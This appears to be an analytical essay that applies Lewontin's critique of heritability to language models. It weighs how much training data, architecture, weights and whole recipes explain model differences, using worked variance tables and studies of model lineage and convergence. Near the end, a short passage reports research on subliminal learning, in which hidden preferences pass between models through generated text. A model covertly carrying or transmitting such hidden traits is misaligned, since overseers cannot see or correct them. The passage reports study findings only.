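Heritability is not the proportion of a trait that genes cause, though people often read it that way. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, used a brick wall to explain why. If two men both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of what he contributed. If one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Data and architecture are like the mortar and the bricks, because learning requires both a network and text for it to read.

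Geneticists therefore divide up the differences between individuals. An invented example shows what happens when we do this with models. Three architectures each train on three data mixtures, and we measure some trait:

| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture 1 | 18 | 38 | 58 |
| Architecture 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Architecture 3 | 22 | 42 | 62 |

The average score is 40. The choice of data mixture moves a score by −20, 0 or +20, and the choice of architecture moves it by −2, 0 or +2. The variance from the data mixture is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3, or about 267, and the variance from architecture is about 2.7. The data mixture therefore accounts for 99% of the total variance.

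Now suppose every developer moves to nearly the same web text, so the remaining differences between mixtures are worth only −1, 0 or +1. The variance from data falls to about 0.67 while the variance from architecture stays at 2.7, so data's share is 20%. Each model still depends on its text as much as before, and a developer who went back to mixture 1 would still lose 20 points. Reading English is an extreme case, because language models learn it from their training text, but nearly all of them can do it, so data explains almost none of the variation.

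Lewontin was mainly worried about the opposite error, concluding from high heritability that a trait can't be changed. He pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still be completely altered by a simple change in the environment, as doctors know from treating inborn errors of metabolism.

The same arithmetic can be applied to real scores. Merrill and colleagues tested a transformer and their hybrid before and after mid-training on a new mixture, which gives a two-by-two table for each skill. The mid-training stage accounts for 99% of the variance in math, 98% in coding and 57% on MMLU Pro, where architecture accounts for 42%. Part of the effect comes from the extra tokens and altered settings, so these shares slightly overstate the effect of the data. They also come from only four models, and architecture would probably have accounted for much more if the team had compared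 the transformer with an LSTM.

### When the effect of the data depends on the architecture

The example so far assumes that a given mixture helps every architecture equally. Here is a case where it doesn't:

| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture X | 10 | 30 |
| Architecture Y | 30 | 10 |

Both rows and both columns average 20, so neither data nor architecture has any average effect. An analysis of variance therefore assigns 0% of the variance to each and 100% to their interaction, even though changing the data moves every model by 20 points.

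Data's share also depends on how common each architecture is. If nine models in ten use architecture X and the mixtures remain evenly split, the averages for the two mixtures become 12 and 28, and data's share rises from 0% to 64%. If every model uses X, data's share is 100%. Since nearly all deployed language models are transformers, a high share for data among them may partly reflect how little their architectures vary.

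Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose one architecture scores 0 on one data mixture and 40 on another, while a second architecture scores 20 on both. The variance across the four models is 200. If all developers standardize on the first architecture, the variance doubles to 400.

He thought researchers should study the whole table of what each genotype produces in each environment, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. His example was fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome, raised at three temperatures. The survival curves crossed, so the best version at one temperature was not the best at another. Nobody can draw such curves for people, because the same genotype can't grow up several times.

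With models, researchers can train one design on many texts, and some have tested a few combinations of design and data. Scrambling the numbers in the training text badly hurt the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, but their LSTM was already doing so poorly that it could hardly get worse. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on the same examples and found that the amount of misbehavior varied widely.

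According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, but Pearson and Tal cautiously defend heritability despite these problems, and Sesardic defends it strongly. Much of the dispute is about whether interactions are large, which experiments can settle. In the Olmo scores, interactions account for only 0.1% to 1.4% of the variance. Lewontin's reply to this kind of evidence was that a narrow range of conditions usually hides most of the interaction, and the Olmo scores cover a narrow range, since they come from two related designs from one lab.

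But even with no interaction, the shares don't carry over from one population to another. The three-by-three table has no interaction, and data's share still fell from 99% to 20%. The size of each effect does carry over in that case, such as 20 points for a change of mixture, and it is more useful for deciding what to train on.

### What convergence implies for data's share

Claim A, convergence on the same data, is evidence that architecture explains little of the variation in how models predict ordinary words. The Parc models that Michaelov and colleagues trained agreed closely on these words whether or not they had the same architecture. This doesn't show that data explains the rest of the variation, because all 18 models were trained on the same collection of web pages. The small differences among them come from architecture and seed.

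The more that models trained on different data converge (Claim B), the less of the difference between them data can explain. If they converged fully on some trait, the data effects for that trait in the first table would shrink toward zero, even if developers used very different texts.

Data might account for 20% of the variance because every developer uses much the same text, or because developers use different texts and it makes little difference. Lewontin described the same problem in genetics, where genetic variance can be small because genes barely affect the trait or because everyone in the population has the same ones. Analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to train a model on text unlike anyone else's and see whether the trait changes. For skills and factual knowledge, it changes a lot.

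### Common descent and common pressure

Two models might be alike through common descent, because they share a corpus, copied weights or text written by the same older model. They might also be alike through common pressure, because they separately learned the same thing by facing the same task and the same world. Similarly, eagles and sparrows both inherited wings from a winged ancestor, while bats evolved wings separately because wings are useful for flying. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about common pressure, whereas claim C requires common descent.

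Some researchers have borrowed the geneticists' tools for reconstructing family trees. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, treat a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the beginnings of math solutions and computer programs, sampled short continuations, and compared the first four characters. For each pair of models they computed

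S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. With a single prompt, if one model continues with "then" 80% of the time and "thus" 20%, and another splits 60–40, S is 0.94. A model that always writes "thus" has an S of only 0.24 with the first one. The distance between two models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

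Using the math prompts, the method exactly reconstructed the publicly known family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. It also placed OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model near one another. Each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Yax and colleagues point to this shared source as an explanation.

The Mistral result is good evidence that output preserves traces of ancestry. The Common Crawl cluster is weaker evidence, because those models are also similar in age and ability. The tree in *LLM DNA* (2025), also built from how models behave, broadly follows known lineages, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. But it also follows release dates and the shift from encoder-decoder to decoder-only designs. All of these changed together, so it is hard to tell which the tree reflects. Both studies also use the same algorithm, which will draw a tree from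 any table of distances, whether or not descent produced them.

Shared ancestry also means that the large surveys contain fewer independent observations than models. If 100 of the 349 Hugging Face models that Kim and colleagues compared were fine-tuned from Llama, the agreement among those 100 would be closer to one observation than to 100. Developer, architecture, size and accuracy together explained 34% of the variation in how often the 349 models made the same mistakes. On the Helm leaderboard, developer and accuracy alone explained 61%. Shared text could account for much of the remaining variation or very little of it.

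The problem is worse for closed models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events that have since resolved. The errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper explains by overlapping training data, similar post-training or similar architectures. But the errors would correlate even without these similarities, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen, their errors will correlate at about 0.86. Skilled forecasters would have a lower baseline, but it wouldn't be zero, so the correlations may be weak evidence of shared ancestry.

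### Can models be alike without a shared corpus?

The cleanest test of common pressure would use models trained on texts that have nothing in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that nobody can get fully independent data at the scale of current models, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world is an open question.

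Smaller models trained in different languages represent translated sentences similarly. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate corpora and vocabularies. They audited the non-English corpora used in the main analysis and found at most 0.1% English. They gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled which sentence went with which. For individual words, the scores were 0.38 and 0.03.

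They also fitted a rotation that maps an English model's internal states onto a German model's. When they inserted a rotated English state into the German model during a fill-in question about a capital city, the German model's answer usually changed to the English one. One of their measures is looser, counting any increase in the probability of the English answer as a success. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the two models store such facts in a similar form.

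This is the best evidence here that two language models can become alike without sharing text, though I have reservations about how much it proves. The corpora describe the same world, which is what common pressure means, but they may also contain translations of the same articles, and any similarity that comes from those would be a form of descent. A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and the same names and numbers, which can raise CKA without any shared understanding. However, the alignment grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and length and punctuation alone shouldn't produce that growth.

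Finally, the models had not converged completely, and the content and form of the text still made a difference. The CKA between English and German models was 0.82, but between Chinese and Arabic models it was only 0.64. The difference in syntax between two languages best predicted how well their models aligned.

Architecture is another possible source of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that transformers start out alike because of their design and that training drives them apart. These results are a good reason to include untrained models in any comparison. But Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA is high for wide networks even when they are unrelated, and Mahner and colleagues, using a different measure, found almost nothing in common between untrained vision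 models. I doubt that training makes models less alike in any way that matters for behavior.

### Evidence that could separate descent from pressure

Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of language models on documents from the same sources, with none, half or all of the documents in common. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of face photos, and the networks still generated nearly identical faces. If language models behaved the same way, sharing a distribution would be enough to make them similar, and sharing particular documents would matter little. Two companies that crawl the web separately would then end up with similar models without copying from each other.

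Arbitrary details that two models share are also evidence of common ancestry. A shared correct answer is poor evidence, because good models tend to give correct answers anyway, and a shared tempting wrong answer is only a little better. An identical invented name, or a false claim that appears on one obscure page, is much stronger evidence, because nothing about the task favors it. Kim and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on wrong answers between a Google model and a Writer model, which is also suspicious because tempting answers alone could hardly produce it.

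Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the training objective. Vision networks that learned different tasks from the same images varied considerably in how similar they were to other models. Shi and colleagues' two contrastive objectives also led to different neighbor lists on the same images. Both results suggest that some of the similarity between language models comes from the objective they nearly all share, next-word prediction.

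### What developers actually copy

On Hugging Face, most of the documented family relationships involve weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected 1.86 million models, including IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. They used each model's license, task, supported languages and other metadata tags as a stand-in for DNA. To measure how closely two models resemble each other, they compared the terms in their metadata, giving more weight to rare terms.

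Models in the same family tree were much more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tuned siblings were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child, which wouldn't happen if each child changed at random. Suppose 60% of a parent's children switch some tag to the same new value, such as English only. A child then matches its parent 40% of the time, while two siblings match each other 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the children that switched had each chosen a different value, siblings would match only 16% of the time.

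So developers tend to change models in the same direction. Licenses drifted from restrictive to permissive, even where the original terms may not have allowed it, and multilingual models had children that list only English. About 15% of children had a different license from their parent, and 23% had a different task. These changes are too rare to produce the sibling pattern by themselves, because that would require more than half of the children to make the same change. The pattern probably comes from other tags or from large families. Large families dominate the averages because a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings.

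The study is less informative about claim C than its size suggests. Its traits are labels that people fill in, and a developer can change a child model's license without changing any weights. The study also includes only the relationships that developers recorded, and it counts models of different sizes from one company as separate families even if they share their training text.

Olmo Hybrid started from random weights but reused most of Olmo 3's data and settings. Post-training datasets are even easier to reuse, because anyone can apply them to any model. Itzhak and colleagues found community versions of both Llama 2 and Mistral trained on Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers also used, and others trained on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The ShareGPT versions therefore learned partly from an OpenAI model, though they share no weights with it.

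Text written by a model can carry more than its visible content. Subliminal learning failed between Qwen and OLMo, which suggested that teacher and student need the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts this. Preferences passed between small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both. They also passed in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million weights, which can't have the same starting weights. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, preferences also passed between models pretrained on different corpora.

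The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, so a shared corpus may give two models enough common structure for one to pass a hidden preference to the other. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from this yet, given how fragile Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning to be.

Models pass on what they learn, but organisms don't, as Weismann's experiments showed in the 19th century. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls passing on learned improvements Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist associated with the idea that organisms do this, and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. A fine-tuning set is part of the environment for the model that trains on it, but once someone copies the resulting weights, its effects are part of the next model's inheritance. The line between genes and environment, which a heritability estimate depends on, therefore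 moves from one generation to the next.

### The case for data

The argument for data is that much of it usually carries over to the next model, even when the developer discards the old weights and changes the architecture. The same data can train different architectures, as the hybrid and transformer versions of Olmo show, and changing the data has large effects on a model's skills and knowledge. Betker went further, writing that names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

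The main objection is that the data developers pass on may not be the data that makes models differ. Web text is inherited, but it explains few differences because most developers use broadly similar text. The filters, the mid-training mixture and the post-training sets vary more, but developers keep revising them, so they are more like mutations than an inheritance. Claim C holds only if some differences in data persist from one generation to the next, for example because one company keeps its own private sources for years. Kim and colleagues found a small gap in shared exam mistakes between same-company pairs of models and other pairs, which suggests that such differences are modest, though shared exam mistakes are just one trait.

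### The case for weights

A model inherits most completely when it starts from its parent's weights. They contain what the parent learned from its data, the effects of its architecture, and the accidents of its random seed, which retraining on the same data would not reproduce. A BERT that happened to learn the shortcut will probably pass it on to models fine-tuned from it, while a retrained BERT might not have it. Most people who build on open models use the weights.

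However, weights only pass on what an earlier training recipe put there, so they aren't really a rival explanation to data. This inheritance also ends with every new pretraining run, and weights can't easily be moved into a different architecture. Among the Stable Diffusion versions, shared training images seemed to matter more than shared starting weights.

### The case for the whole recipe

If data and architecture interact, as in the two-by-two table, neither accounts for a fixed share of the result, and it makes more sense to treat the recipe as the unit that models inherit. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a literal genome for a model, and it fits this view. Its small language models have genomes made of code that specifies the network, and they copy themselves with occasional errors, so they have both inheritance and variation.

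The parts of real training recipes also tend to be correlated, which adds another term to the variance. Suppose half the labs have better data, worth +5 points, and a better architecture, worth +2, while the other half have −5 and −2. The total variance is 7², or 49. Data alone accounts for 25 and architecture for 4. The remaining 20, or 41% of the total, comes from the correlation between the two, and there is no right way to divide it between them.

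But the claim that models inherit their recipe is hard to disprove, because it rules out almost nothing except the random seed. It also doesn't help a developer choose between working on data and working on architecture. Developers usually keep some parts of a recipe and replace others, as the Olmo team did when it kept the data and replaced three quarters of the attention layers. We learn what a single part does from comparisons like that one.
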